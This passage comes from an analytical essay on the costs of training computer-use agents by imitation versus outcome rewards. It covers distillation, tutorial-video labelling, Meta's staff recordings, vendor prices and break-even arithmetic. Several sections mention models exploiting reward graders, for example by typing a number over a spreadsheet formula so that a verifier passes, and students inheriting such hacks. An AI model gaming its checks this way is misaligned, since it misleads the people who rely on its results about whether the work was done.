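The human recordings added only 2.3 points by themselves, and even less when mixed with Claude's full attempts. They were more useful as a source of situations in which Claude could suggest the next action. According to He and colleagues, the difference of almost ten points arose because an early mistake in a full attempt could lead Claude into a worse situation, and the student then learned from what Claude did there. When Claude only suggested the next action, it always started from a state that a person had reached competently. However, He and colleagues apparently trained on all 3,120 of Claude's attempts, whereas Yang and colleagues had used tests to discard the failures, so the comparison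 may overstate the new method's advantage.

The student solved about five more tasks than its teacher, which is too few to show that imitation made it better than the teacher. Of the 42 tasks in LibreOffice, an office package, Claude solved one and the student two. Most of the student's improvement came from better planning, with longer reasoning and more checking. The researchers saw no significant improvement in its knowledge of the programs or the accuracy of its clicks.

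Distilled demonstrations can be slow to collect when the teacher model has to operate a real desktop. Claude's full attempts took 900 hours in total, or about 17 minutes each, much longer than the annotators needed. Collecting the single-step alternatives took three hours on the same hardware.

PC Agent-E's score also fell, from 36.0% to 31.4%, when the researchers raised its limit from 30 steps to 50, mainly because it didn't notice when it had finished and went on to undo its own work. The researchers attribute this to the recordings, over 90% of which had no more than 15 steps, and suggest adding longer ones. Outcome rewards would penalise this mistake directly, since an attempt that ends with the work undone fails. The researchers fine-tuned the agent by imitation alone, with no RL stage, and it still failed almost two-thirds of its tests.

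### Why trailing laboratories distil more

Commercial laboratories also use model output in place of paid demonstrations. ChinaTalk gives the example of training a model to make slides. A developer using rewards might buy a copy of PowerPoint from a data vendor, along with a rubric written by consultants and designers. With distillation, the developer instead has a stronger model generate many good slide decks and trains on them, which ChinaTalk says takes significantly less money and computing.

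A laboratory can only do this if somebody else has a better model. That may be another reason trailing laboratories lean towards SFT, besides the difficulty of large RL pipelines, which a founder described to Barber and Denain. Nobody is offering the leading laboratories cheap demonstrations of skills their own models lack, so their continued use of RL is weak evidence against the cost explanation.

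Trailing laboratories are therefore the better test, and they still use RL. According to ChinaTalk, distillation happens during SFT and RL comes afterwards. ChinaTalk also found at least nine American companies that sell training data, including RL environments, to Chinese laboratories. Those laboratories can copy stronger models and still pay for rewards, as the capability explanation predicts. They might also have other reasons to pay. For instance, a developer can keep using an environment it has bought even if the owner of a stronger model cuts off access to that model.

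Each stage's contribution seems to vary between models. According to ChinaTalk, Mistral Large 4 made its major gains through RL on a variety of benchmarks, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seemed to gain more from SFT. This may be because Chinese labs distil more, so they have better examples for SFT. ChinaTalk also argues that the first half of the improvement is much easier than the second. If so, a stage that adds fewer points could still be harder to replace.

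Leading laboratories also train models by imitation, but the examples come from their own models. Barber and Denain report that laboratories reuse successful attempts from RL as training examples in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the final fine-tuning. DeepSeek had done something similar when it trained R1 on solutions from models that had already been through RL. Most customers still buy environments for RL, but one founder who builds them said it would be "pretty hard" to tell how much customers use them for RL and how much for generating good trajectories. Spending on environments is therefore an imperfect measure of how much the laboratories rely on outcome rewards.

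### What the teacher cost

A developer that distils from a teacher model pays to generate and check the teacher's attempts, but not for the outcome-reward training that usually gave the teacher its skill. DeepSeek paid for both the training and the data, and its RL run for R1-Zero cost about 20 times as much as creating R1's SFT data.

If a teacher cost T to train and n developers copy it, the full cost of N distilled demonstrations for each of them is

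T/n + N(p + q)

where p is the price of one attempt by the teacher and q the cost of checking it. With enough students, the first term becomes small, so distillation can be cheap even when the calculation includes the teacher. But somebody has to pay T first, and as long as the teacher's skill comes from outcome rewards, distillation can't replace them across the whole industry.

Better models lower the cost of reward design as well as the cost of demonstrations, because developers can use them to build environments and write graders. ChinaTalk points out that a developer could use GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, either to make slides for SFT or to build the slide-making environment. A stronger model therefore doesn't necessarily make imitation more cost-effective than reward design.

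The student may also learn its teacher's reward hacks. Filtering the attempts with the same verifier that let the hacks through wouldn't remove them, since a number typed over the formula in cell B11 would pass again. But per-step imitation doesn't reward the student for finding new hacks, so it should be limited to those in its data and whatever it generalises from them.

PC Agent-E was trained on histories that came from people, but most of the actions it copied came from Claude. A developer who wants to train on human behaviour alone needs many human demonstrations, and millions of hours of them already exist on video.

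### Working out the clicks in a tutorial video

A software tutorial on YouTube shows somebody using a program, but the video file doesn't record where they clicked or which keys they pressed. Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Watch and Learn*, trained a model to infer each action from two successive screens. If Oₜ is the screen before the action and Oₜ₊₁ the screen after it, this inverse dynamics model estimates

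p(aₜ | Oₜ, Oₜ₊₁)

The inverse model infers an action from the screens before and after it, which is much easier than choosing the next action without seeing the result, as an agent has to. If a menu is closed on the first screen and open on the second, the person probably clicked on it.

The inverse model needed examples with known actions. The researchers collected them by running automated browsing sessions on live web pages, recording more than 600,000 transitions. No person had to label these, because the program that performed each action could also record it. On held-out examples, the inverse model identified the whole action correctly, including the position of a click or the text typed, 91.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, did so 70.5% of the time.

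If the errors were independent, all the actions in a ten-step trajectory would be labeled correctly about 42% of the time with the inverse model and 3% of the time with Gemini. Accuracy on tutorials could be lower, since the test examples came from web pages and many of the videos show desktop programs. Such errors do fairly little harm in per-step imitation because each action is scored separately, so a wrong label mostly affects one step.

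Song and colleagues searched for tutorials on 69 programs, from code editors to audio software. Another model removed segments that showed a speaker's face or a zoomed or blurred screen. The inverse model then labelled 53,125 videos, producing one trajectory from each. The researchers fine-tuned two small open models on these trajectories and tested them on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, and on WindowsAgentArena. For comparison, they labelled the same videos with TongUI, an earlier method that uses an existing agent to predict the actions. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

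| Model | Benchmark | Before training | With TongUI's labels | With Watch and Learn's labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OSWorld | 1.9 | 5.4 | 13.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | OSWorld | 27.3 | 23.8 | 31.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | WindowsAgentArena | 18.1 | 12.9 | 24.0 |

Qwen, which had no special training in using computers, gained the most. UI-TARS, which already had such training, gained only 3.8 points on OSWorld from all 53,125 trajectories. It got worse when trained on TongUI's labels, which UI-TARS itself had produced, so cheap demonstrations with poor labels can make a model worse.

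Watch and Learn justifies its method by the expense of paid recordings. OpenCUA, an earlier project that recorded people doing tasks on computers, paid about $1.45 per task and took six months to collect its recordings. At that price, 53,125 trajectories would have cost about $77,000, a small sum for Google, where most of the Watch and Learn team worked. Cost was therefore hardly an obstacle for a large company when the tasks were short and almost anyone could do them. Videos save more money when the demonstrator needs a skill, as in audio production or data analysis, and they also save months of collection.

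Watch and Learn used imitation without RL. It proposes exploring RL next, using the trajectories as initial demonstrations or to help design rewards.

### Using a recording without training on it

Song and colleagues also put a few relevant trajectories into the prompts of larger models. This raised the OSWorld score of Claude 4 Sonnet from 43.9% to 45.5% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 21.8% to 24.3%. Randomly chosen videos didn't change o3's score, so the benefit came from showing how to do the particular task.

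Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built an agent around this idea in *ShowUI-Aloha*. A person records a task once, and the system turns the raw log of clicks and keystrokes into a written account of each step, the likely intention behind it and the expected result. When the agent later gets a similar task, it plans its actions from this account and adapts them to what is on the screen.

To automate one recurring job, a company may therefore need only a single demonstration and no training for that job. This makes human recordings useful even to developers who have little need for imitation learning. But each new kind of job needs a new recording, and the agent still depends on the skills its underlying models learned in training.

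### Eleven million hours of screen recordings

A much larger project trains on video from the start. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes FDM-1, which a small San Francisco company trained in three stages:

1. Contractors labelled 40,000 hours of screen recordings, and the company trained an inverse dynamics model on them.
2. The inverse model labelled the company's collection of 11 million hours of video.
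3. The company used part of that collection to train FDM-1 to predict the next key press or mouse movement from everything before it.

The inverse model uses both earlier and later frames because some actions become visible only afterwards. Copying text, for example, changes nothing on the screen until the person pastes it.

Each hour of contractor data made it possible to label about 275 hours of video, which on paper saves a great deal on labour. At $15 to $20 an hour, the range in which Deel found 30% of AI trainers, 40,000 hours of contractor work would cost $600,000 to $800,000, while paying people to record 11 million hours would cost $165 million to $220 million. Sequoia Capital's *Standard Intelligence*, a page by one of the company's investors, puts the price of the storage cluster at under $500,000, or less than five cents per hour of video.

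Standard Intelligence's FDM-1 comes closest to what the cost explanation predicts. The company argues that existing datasets are tiny because contractors' annotations are expensive. The usual recipe fine-tunes a model on such data and then needs an RL environment for each task. Once the company had cheap labels, it went back to next-action prediction, and its published recipe has no RL stage.

It is unclear how good the resulting agent is. In the company's demonstrations, FDM-1 shapes a gear in Blender, a 3D modelling program, and finds a bug in a mock banking app. It also steered a car around a block in San Francisco after fine-tuning on less than an hour of driving data. The measurements come from the company's own tests of skills such as hitting a target with the mouse, which are weak evidence of whether the model could do an analyst's work.

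In those tests, machine-labelled video produced better mouse control than the contractors' recordings. The contractors' recordings taught typing and verbal skills faster, probably because the machine labels contained more mistakes. The contractors' recordings also ran out sooner, so the company had to stop testing them early. The results suggest that, for some skills, the quantity of data matters more than its accuracy per hour. They also suggest that a mixture of the two sources might work best, and the company says it will consider one.

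In *A Brief Fundraising Update*, which announces $75 million in new investment, Standard Intelligence predicts superhuman performance on general computer tasks and compares this to current language models' superhuman performance on coding. The comparison is awkward for a company that relies on imitation, since the leading coding models were also trained with a great deal of RL. The company also argues that transformative AI will have to actively explore new environments and build skills there, which it calls a substantial shift from current training. So it doesn't expect to reach its long-term goal by copying recordings alone.

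### Meta records its own staff

VentureBeat suggested that companies could use Watch and Learn's method to turn their own recordings into training data. Meta took a more direct approach in April 2026, when it began installing software on its US employees' work computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take some screenshots, according to Roytburg's *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (2026). Meta called this the Model Capability Initiative.

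Meta's stated purpose in tracking employees' computer activity was to teach models basic computer skills. Mathur (2026), in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, quotes an internal announcement that models excelled at research and coding but still struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Staff could help just by doing their daily work, according to News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training*.

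Meta was already paying these employees, so each extra demonstration cost it almost nothing in labour. A thousand employees each working 1,800 hours a year would produce 1.8 million hours of recordings, 45 times as much as the contractors labelled for FDM-1.

However, workplace recordings are harder to prepare than paid demonstrations. As Zhang and colleagues explain, people at work do many things over long periods, and a recording has no markers showing where one task ends and the next begins. It also has no description of what the person was trying to do. A model has to infer both before the recording can serve as a demonstration, and somebody has to judge whether the work was good enough to copy.

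Consent was a bigger problem. Employees couldn't opt out at launch, according to TechTarget, and Meta's software covered sites including Google, LinkedIn and Wikipedia. American law gave staff little protection, since companies that give notice can generally monitor employees, as Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents* explains. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition to end the programme. They worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were training their own replacements. In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, which the petitioners considered inadequate.

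Meta had promised safeguards for sensitive content and said managers would have no access to the data. Then one of its engineers discovered that people across the company could see what the software had collected, including private conversations. Meta paused the programme that month, as Washenko reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company* (2026). In mid-September, Mathur described it as still suspended, and Meta had indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. A voluntary programme would probably collect less data unless Meta paid people to join, which would bring back some of the labour cost it had avoided.

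Meta hasn't explained how it used the recordings or whether it trained any model on them, so outsiders can't tell how useful they were. Its stated purpose suggests that it meant the recordings to prepare models for further training or to fill gaps, not to replace RL. The day before the announcement, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that the company would build up data and evaluations for their daily work, according to News Ghana. Such evaluations could also supply outcome rewards.

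### OpenAI asks contractors for finished work

OpenAI has asked contractors for work they did in current or previous jobs. In *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real Past Work Samples to Benchmark AI*, Hills uses documents that WIRED obtained to describe a project that OpenAI runs partly through the training-data company Handshake AI. For each task, contractors supply the original request from a manager or client and the work they delivered. According to Storyboard18, OpenAI wants the actual files, such as presentations, spreadsheets or code repositories, and doesn't accept summaries.

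The contractor has already done the work, so OpenAI doesn't have to pay for the hours or days it originally took. But the files may belong to a former employer or contain a client's secrets. OpenAI told contractors to remove confidential and personal information. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* mentions a tool it gave them for this, called "Superstar Scrubbing". Legal experts told the press that the approach still carried significant intellectual-property risks, because it relied on each contractor to recognise what was confidential. Any mistake would also harm the companies that own the documents, which never agreed to take part.

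Hills says the files are for evaluating and benchmarking agents, while Outlook Business reports that they are also for training. Like GDPval's tasks, the files contain the finished work but not the steps behind it, so they suit grading better than step-by-step imitation. OpenAI could use SFT on the files to teach a model to produce similar documents, but not to operate the programs people use to make them. If the files serve as reference answers for graders, OpenAI is using cheap human work to lower the cost of rewards.

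## What laboratories paid in 2025 and 2026, and where costs break even

Laboratories rarely publish what they pay for training data. Most known prices come from vendors, journalists and anonymous interviews, and more of these prices are for environments and tasks than for recorded demonstrations.

### Prices of environments and tasks

The most complete price information comes from 18 people whom Barber and Denain interviewed around the start of 2026. Several of them agreed on a range of $200 to $2,000 per task. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee gave a figure of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Contracts often run to seven figures a quarter.

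Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, explain that vendors hire overseas developers to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash. OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies to develop ChatGPT Agent, its web-browsing agent. It pays for each copy once and can reuse it for later models.

A laboratory pays four to five times as much to be an environment's only customer, according to two founders whom Barber and Denain interviewed separately. Since a finished environment costs almost nothing to sell again, the vendor is mostly charging for the sales it gives up. Exclusivity lets the buyer keep its training plans private. Another reason to pay for it, according to ChinaTalk, is that Chinese laboratories reportedly buy the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI, because those companies have already found out which ones work.

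The largest reported budget is Anthropic's. In September 2025, The Information reported that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Barber and Denain relay this report, but it is unknown whether Anthropic spent the money. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million individual tasks, or about 460,000 eight-hour expert demonstrations at the $2,160 estimated earlier. A leading laboratory considering this budget could therefore have afforded human demonstrations in large numbers. Data still costs less than computing. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 was around $19 billion.

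### What vendors' revenue includes

Mercor, which recruits experts, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models. These figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained, as relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. By June, Mercor's annualized monthly revenue was $2 billion. It pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, so a laboratory pays roughly $1.50 for every dollar that reaches an expert.

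Kourabi and Patel believe that the data vendor Surge earns close to $1 billion a year. Smaller vendors can also do well. Jerry Wu, chief executive of Halluminate, told Inc. Russia that the nine-person company, which builds simulated financial work, has passed $50 million in annualised revenue.

These sums can cover more than rewards. According to Kourabi and Patel, contractors design tasks, write example solutions, specify the rewards and sometimes grade a model's attempts, and a vendor may bill for all of this work together. Scale AI's sales catalogue, *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, offers both RL environments and step-by-step recordings of professionals using office software. Scale said in February 2026 that almost half of its new training-data projects involved RL environments, according to Inc. Russia.

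The widely reported figure of $500 million a year for Chinese laboratories' purchases from American vendors has the same problem. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that the figure covers data-labelling firms' services in general, with no separate estimate for environments.

Vendors are investing as if demand will move further towards environments. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that had rebuilt hundreds of business applications for training agents. Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, quotes Mercor's chief executive, Foody, as saying that models can now learn almost any task that people can define and score, and that environments have become the constraint. This is partly a sales pitch, since Mercor had just bought a company that makes environments.

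### Computing for each task

The purchase price of a task doesn't include the computing needed to train on it. Erdil and colleagues arrived at their figure of $2,400 per task, in August 2025, as follows:

1. An attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task took about 20,000 tokens, but attempts at the tasks laboratories were then training on took about 100,000. Lengths were growing about fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 tokens a year later.
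2. xAI charged $15 per million output tokens for Grok 4, its leading model at the time. At that price, 500,000 tokens cost $7.50.
3. With 64 attempts per task, one training run costs $480.
4. If the laboratory uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400.

Erdil and colleagues run Mechanize, which sells RL environments for software engineering, and several of the inputs to their estimate are probably too high. They assume groups of 64 attempts, a figure they take from DeepSeek-R1, but its developers reported 16 per question. With 16, the total would be $600. They also price every token at the output rate, although much of an agent's transcript is files and command results that it reads, which usually cost less to process.

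In a forum discussion of these costs, one commenter estimated that a long attempt costs $0.10 to $1 and that each task is attempted 100 to 1,000 times in total, which comes to $10 to $1,000 per task. The commenter expected laboratories to train on many smaller tasks, and thought public prices could easily be three times what a laboratory pays for its own computing. On this view, laboratories would spend about a tenth as much on environments as on the computing to train with them, because they can buy more computing quickly but can't find good environments as fast.

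Erdil and colleagues also predicted that within about a year laboratories would spend a few thousand dollars on each task for their flagship models. Among the prices Barber and Denain collected about five months later, only the top of the usual range came close to this. Evidence from later in 2026 is indirect. Wu told Inc. Russia that environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to keep improving the best models, which probably makes them more expensive to build. But laboratories still use cheap tasks too. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, according to Kourabi and Patel. At $2,000 each, those would have cost $49 million, far more than it costs to produce them with automated pipelines. The prediction may have come true for the hardest tasks, but it doesn't hold for the whole market.

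### The price of a reliable grader

Most published prices can't separate the cost of a grader from the cost of the task around it. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForge RL*, come closest, because they generated tasks for both kinds of training with the same pipeline. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, carried out five stages:

1. They proposed tasks based on realistic uses of a computer.
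2. They removed duplicates and poor ideas.
3. They built a working environment for each remaining task and, for RL, a program to grade the result.
4. They had another model attempt the task.
5. They inspected the attempt and its score, repaired any faults, and tested again until the task passed every check.

For SFT, the researchers skipped the testing and repairs. They needed to judge each of the teacher model's attempts only once, to decide whether to keep it, so they asked GPT-5.4 whether the attempt had succeeded. For RL, the grader had to judge repeated attempts consistently.

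| Kind of task | For SFT, without a tested grader | For RL, with a tested grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday tool use, such as email and helpdesk tickets | $0.86 | $4.36 |
| Using a desktop through the screen | $1.37 | $6.12 |

A tested grader therefore added $3.50 to the price of an everyday task, making it five times as expensive. This comparison covers only task prices, not the teacher's attempts, the training or the researchers' time, and it involved no human demonstrations.

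The paper also gives enough detail to estimate the cost of computing. Training on 252 desktop tasks took 36 hours on eight chips. It ran for 80 steps, each with eight attempts at each of eight tasks, for a total of 5,120 attempts. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for an older chip, the training would cost $576, or about 11 cents per attempt. Newer chips cost more to rent, and the remote machines on which the agent worked would add to the cost. Still, for a small model and short tasks, an attempt costs cents rather than the $7.50 in Mechanize's estimate.

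### The cases side by side

The prices below mix production costs with market prices, and the computing figure for DeepSeek-R1 covers training as well.

| Case | Skilled labour | Price | Reuse | Checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT comparison | 10 minutes | Not published | The reward model can score any number of answers | Two contractors agreed 73% of the time |
| DeepSeek-R1 question | Almost none | About $2.50 of computing | Until the model nearly always solves it | A program compares answers or runs tests |
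| SWE-smith bug | 1.5 seconds | 2.7 cents | Until the model nearly always solves it | The project's existing tests |
| PC Agent-E recording | 3 minutes | About $1 | Any later round of SFT | Annotators corrected their own, then simple rules |
| Desktop task from Yu and colleagues | None for each task | $6.12 | About 20 attempts in one run | A model attempts it and an agent repairs faults |
| Website copy from a vendor | None for the buyer | About $20,000 | Many tasks and later models | The buyer has to find remaining bugs |
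| Task from a vendor | None for the buyer | $200–2,000 | Five runs, as Mechanize assumes | Repeated repairs against reward hacking |
| Successful attempt at METR's longer tasks | 8.8 hours | About $880 at the base rate, before bonuses | Any later round of SFT | The task's own scoring |
| GDPval task | 8.6 hours | $391 by OpenAI's valuation | The expert's work can serve as a reference for any attempt | 109 minutes for an expert to judge an attempt |
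| PaperBench rubric | Several full days | Not published | Every attempt at the same paper | $66 per attempt for a model judge |

The cheapest tasks reuse skilled work that somebody else had already done, while professional work needs paid experts with either method.

### How many demonstrations the same money buys

The earlier formulas give a break-even point. Let D be the cost of one usable demonstration and R the cost of training on M tasks with rewards:

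D = hw/s + q

R = E + M(v + KGc)

The two bills are equal when the developer buys

N* = R/D

demonstrations. If it would take more than N* demonstrations to produce an agent as good as the one that the M tasks produce, rewards are cheaper. If it would take fewer, imitation is.

The next table shows this calculation for 1,000 tasks of two kinds. The desktop worker earns $20 an hour and always succeeds, and someone then spends 90 seconds checking each recording. The professional is the engineer from the earlier eight-hour example. Programs compute the rewards, so grading an attempt costs nothing extra.

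| Item | Six-minute desktop task | Eight-hour professional task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One usable demonstration (D) | $2.50 | $2,160 |
| Environments (E) | Five website copies, $100,000 | One complex product, $300,000 |
| Price of each task (v) | $200 | $2,000 |
| Computing for one attempt (c) | $0.10 | $7.50 |
| Attempts over the task's life (KG) | 5 × 64 = 320 | 5 × 64 = 320 |
| Total for 1,000 tasks (R) | $332,000 | $4.7 million |
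| Break-even number of demonstrations (N*) | 132,800 | 2,176 |

At these prices, rewards become cheaper than demonstrations after about 133 recordings of each desktop task, but after just over two demonstrations of each professional task. The break-even points differ because an expert demonstration costs almost 900 times as much as a desktop recording, while the reward costs only 14 times as much.

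PC Agent-E used 312 recordings for training and Watch and Learn used 53,125, both well below the desktop break-even. SWE-smith used 5,016 trajectories, which is above the professional break-even, and 5,016 eight-hour demonstrations would cost more than twice the reward bill. These are only rough indications, since none of the three projects compared its results with those of an agent trained on 1,000 purchased tasks.

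The break-even changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Change | Desktop | Professional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 132,800 | 2,176 |
| Wages double, but task prices don't | 66,400 | 1,088 |
| Wages and task prices both double | 106,400 | 1,551 |
| The developer pays a vendor 1.5 times the cost of each demonstration | 88,500 | 1,451 |
| One training run instead of five | 122,600 | 1,287 |
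| Ten training runs | 145,600 | 3,287 |
| Each attempt costs a tenth as much | 121,300 | 1,176 |
| Each attempt costs four times as much | 171,200 | 5,509 |
| Exclusive tasks and environments, at 4.5 times the price | 552,800 | 5,903 |

Higher wages favour reward design over demonstrations, but the advantage is smaller when the experts who write the tasks also charge more. Adding a vendor's margin to both costs lowers the professional break-even point to about 1,450 demonstrations.

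More training runs raise the break-even, as long as the old demonstrations remain useful. Running a task again saves the price of a new one but still requires 64 more attempts, while reusing a demonstration costs very little. If each new model needed fresh demonstrations, five runs would require five sets, and imitation would cost less on the professional task only if each set had fewer than 435 demonstrations. Reuse by other customers favours rewards, because it lets a vendor spread the cost of building a task, so exclusivity more than doubles the professional break-even and quadruples the desktop one.

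Computing makes up about half of the reward bill for the longer professional tasks, compared with a tenth for desktop tasks. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls to a thirteenth each year, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. On that trend, attempts would cost a tenth as much in less than a year. But Epoch measured the price of answering multiple-choice science questions, and laboratories keep training better models on longer tasks, which uses up some or all of the saving.

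Using a grader that isn't a program can greatly raise the break-even point. PaperBench's judge costs $66 per attempt, so grading 320 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would add $21 million. The break-even point for demonstrations by professionals would then be about 12,000 demonstrations.

Tasks generated by a model lower the break-even point. The desktop tasks in OpenForge RL cost $1,542 to make, and the training run that used them cost about $576 in computing. The total, about $2,100, would buy only 850 six-minute recordings. Yu and colleagues didn't pay for website copies or vendors' tasks, and they made about 20 attempts per task instead of 320. So even for short desktop work, rewards can be cheap when a model writes the environments and the graders. Yu and colleagues used the tasks to train models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well such tasks would serve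 a frontier model.

Market prices alone don't easily explain OpenAI's purchases for ChatGPT Agent. Even 200 website copies at $20,000 each would have cost $4 million, enough for 1.6 million desktop recordings at $2.50 each. OpenAI may have found that models didn't learn the skill from recordings, which would fit the capability explanation. But OpenAI was also paying for more than rewards, because a model's successful attempts on the copies can be used for later imitation, and the copies can serve as tests.

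### Cost per example and cost per unit of skill

The break-even point is measured in examples, so it doesn't account for how much each one improves the agent. If a demonstration cost half as much as a task but improved the agent only a quarter as much, demonstrations would be the more expensive way to improve it.

Each additional example also tends to improve the model less. Each doubling of WebGPT's demonstrations raised the clone's score by the same amount, so each equal gain cost twice as much as the last. When a model learns from rewards, the value of a task depends on how often the model already solves it. If it solves a task 0.1% of the time, a group of 64 attempts has only a 6% chance of containing a success, and groups without one provide no signal. At $480 per group, the developer pays about $7,700 for each group with a success, compared with about $660 if the model solves the task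 2% of the time. A few demonstrations that raise the success rate from 0.1% to 2% would therefore cut the cost of learning from rewards by more than 90%. Tasks can also become too easy, and Barber and Denain report that a laboratory might discard one once the model passes it around 70% of the time.

The choice of measure also affects which method looks like better value. Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned an agent on 892 attempts by a stronger model, then trained it with RL on 343 tasks. On ClawEval, a test of everyday tool use, SFT raised the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in three attempts from 39.8% to 52.1%, and RL added only 3.8 points. But the share it solved in all three attempts rose from 14.3% to 21.7% with SFT and then to 31.7% with RL. A customer who needs dependable work would value the RL stage more than a customer who can pick the best of several attempts.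 The researchers didn't test what more SFT would have achieved for the same money.

The most detailed study of where an RL budget should go is by He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each combination of the two, changing one while holding the others fixed. They measured loss as −log p, where p is the agent's success rate on held-out tests, and fitted

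L = KD^(−α) + L∞

Here D is the quantity they varied, K is a fitted constant (above, it was the number of runs) and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large D became. A larger α means that adding data helps more.

| What they increased | α | Reduction in removable loss from doubling it | Price of one more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | $4.10 |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | $0.18 |
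| Attempts | 0.11 | 7% | $0.02 |

The exponents are for an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, and the prices are for representative methods of generating each kind of data. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and subject tested.

The study's baseline had 256 environments, 10,240 tasks and eight attempts at each of 256,000 combinations, or about two million attempts at two cents each. At these prices, doubling the environments would cost about $1,050, doubling the tasks about $1,840 and doubling the attempts about $41,000. Adding attempts was also the least useful way to spend more in this setting. In a test on a larger model, dividing the budget according to the fitted formula gave a success rate of 51.3%, compared with 42.9% for spending nearly all of it on attempts.

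Most of the gain from environments came from new settings, such as a different code repository, app or website, and less came from changing the tools within the same setting. In software engineering, replacing 64 variants of one repository with eight variants each of eight repositories raised success in unfamiliar repositories from 18.0% to 26.1%. The researchers calculate that new settings are the best purchase until each costs more than about $40. A $20,000 website copy is far above that limit, but tasks also cost more on the market than in the study. The copy could still be worth buying because it costs 100 times as much as a $200 task, while the $40 limit is about 220 times what the researchers paid for a task.

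The study's trajectories came from models, mostly the one in training, so it did not test human demonstrations. The low return on attempts applies to a model repeating tasks it has already tried, whereas an expert's recording could contain a method that the model would almost never find by itself. Still, the finding counts against assuming that rewards scale cheaply because another attempt costs only c. After enough attempts the model needs new tasks and settings, which also cost money.

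### Repairing rewards that models exploit

A quoted price covers a task as delivered, before the buyer has tested it for reward hacks. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently called resistance to reward hacking the most important sign of quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. One researcher said many copied websites had so many bugs that they were useless.

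Finding these faults takes labour and computing. If none of the agent's attempts succeeds, a person may have to try the task without seeing the solution, to check that it is possible. If many succeed, a person has to read them to see how the agent did it. Founders and researchers said that managing and checking contractors' work was harder than finding the experts.

Some of these costs can be added to the professional example. Suppose a third of the 1,000 tasks need repair, about the share that METR removed or changed in its own collection, and an engineer at $120 an hour spends a day on each. The repairs would cost about $320,000. If the developer discovers the faults only after the model has learned to exploit them, it may have to repeat the run, which would cost another $480,000 in computing. Together, the repairs and the repeated run would raise the reward bill by 17% and the break-even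 from 2,176 demonstrations to about 2,550. One round of repairs is rarely enough, however. Five rounds of repairs and repeated runs would add $4 million in total, nearly doubling the bill.

The early rounds can cost only a few dollars per task when a model does them, as in OpenForge RL's testing stage. But its agents looked for faults in a few attempts by a model that wasn't being trained on the task. A model being trained with RL makes many more attempts, so it can find exploits that this testing misses.

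The developer can usually check each recorded demonstration once, but a grader needs attention for as long as models train against it, and a stronger model may find a fault that earlier ones missed. The vendor's price and the five planned runs don't include that later work or the cost of deploying an agent whose exploits nobody noticed.

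## Limits of imitation that more demonstrations would not remove

A break-even number of demonstrations exists only if enough demonstrations would eventually produce as good an agent as rewards do.

According to the capability explanation, no number of demonstrations is enough. The best case for it rests on four claims, each partly true. An imitator drifts into situations that its demonstrations don't cover. It can't become better than the people it copies. It learns what they did but not what they were thinking. Checking work is easier than doing it, so a model learns more when experts put their effort into a grader. But a limit that a developer could overcome by buying more or different demonstrations is still a matter of cost.

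### Compounding error

An imitator trains only on situations that the expert reached. Suppose the model fixing the workbook clicks one row too high and overwrites the figure in B10. The accountant never did that, so her recordings don't show how to undo it. The model has to guess, and a wrong guess takes it even further from the situations in her recordings.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the loss from imitation errors can grow with the square of the task's length. In a simplified derivation, a task has T steps, each worth one point. In situations from the expert's recordings, the model departs from the expert's action with probability ε at each step.

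1. Until its first mistake, the model has done what the expert would have done, so it is still in familiar situations. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε.
2. In the worst case, the model never recovers. It loses the point for step t and for every later step, or T − t + 1 points.
3. Adding up the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability, gives ε(T + (T−1) + … + 1) = εT(T+1)/2, which is never more than T²ε.

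With ε at 1%, the expected loss is at most 0.55 points on a ten-step task and 50.5 points on a 100-step task. To lower the bound for the longer task to 0.55 points, the developer would have to cut ε to about 0.011%. If ε is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, that takes 92 times as many demonstrations, each ten times as long.

Many agent tasks, however, don't award points for each step. If only the final result counts, a failed attempt loses one point no matter how early it went wrong. The expected loss is then at most the chance of making any mistake. That chance is at most Tε, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

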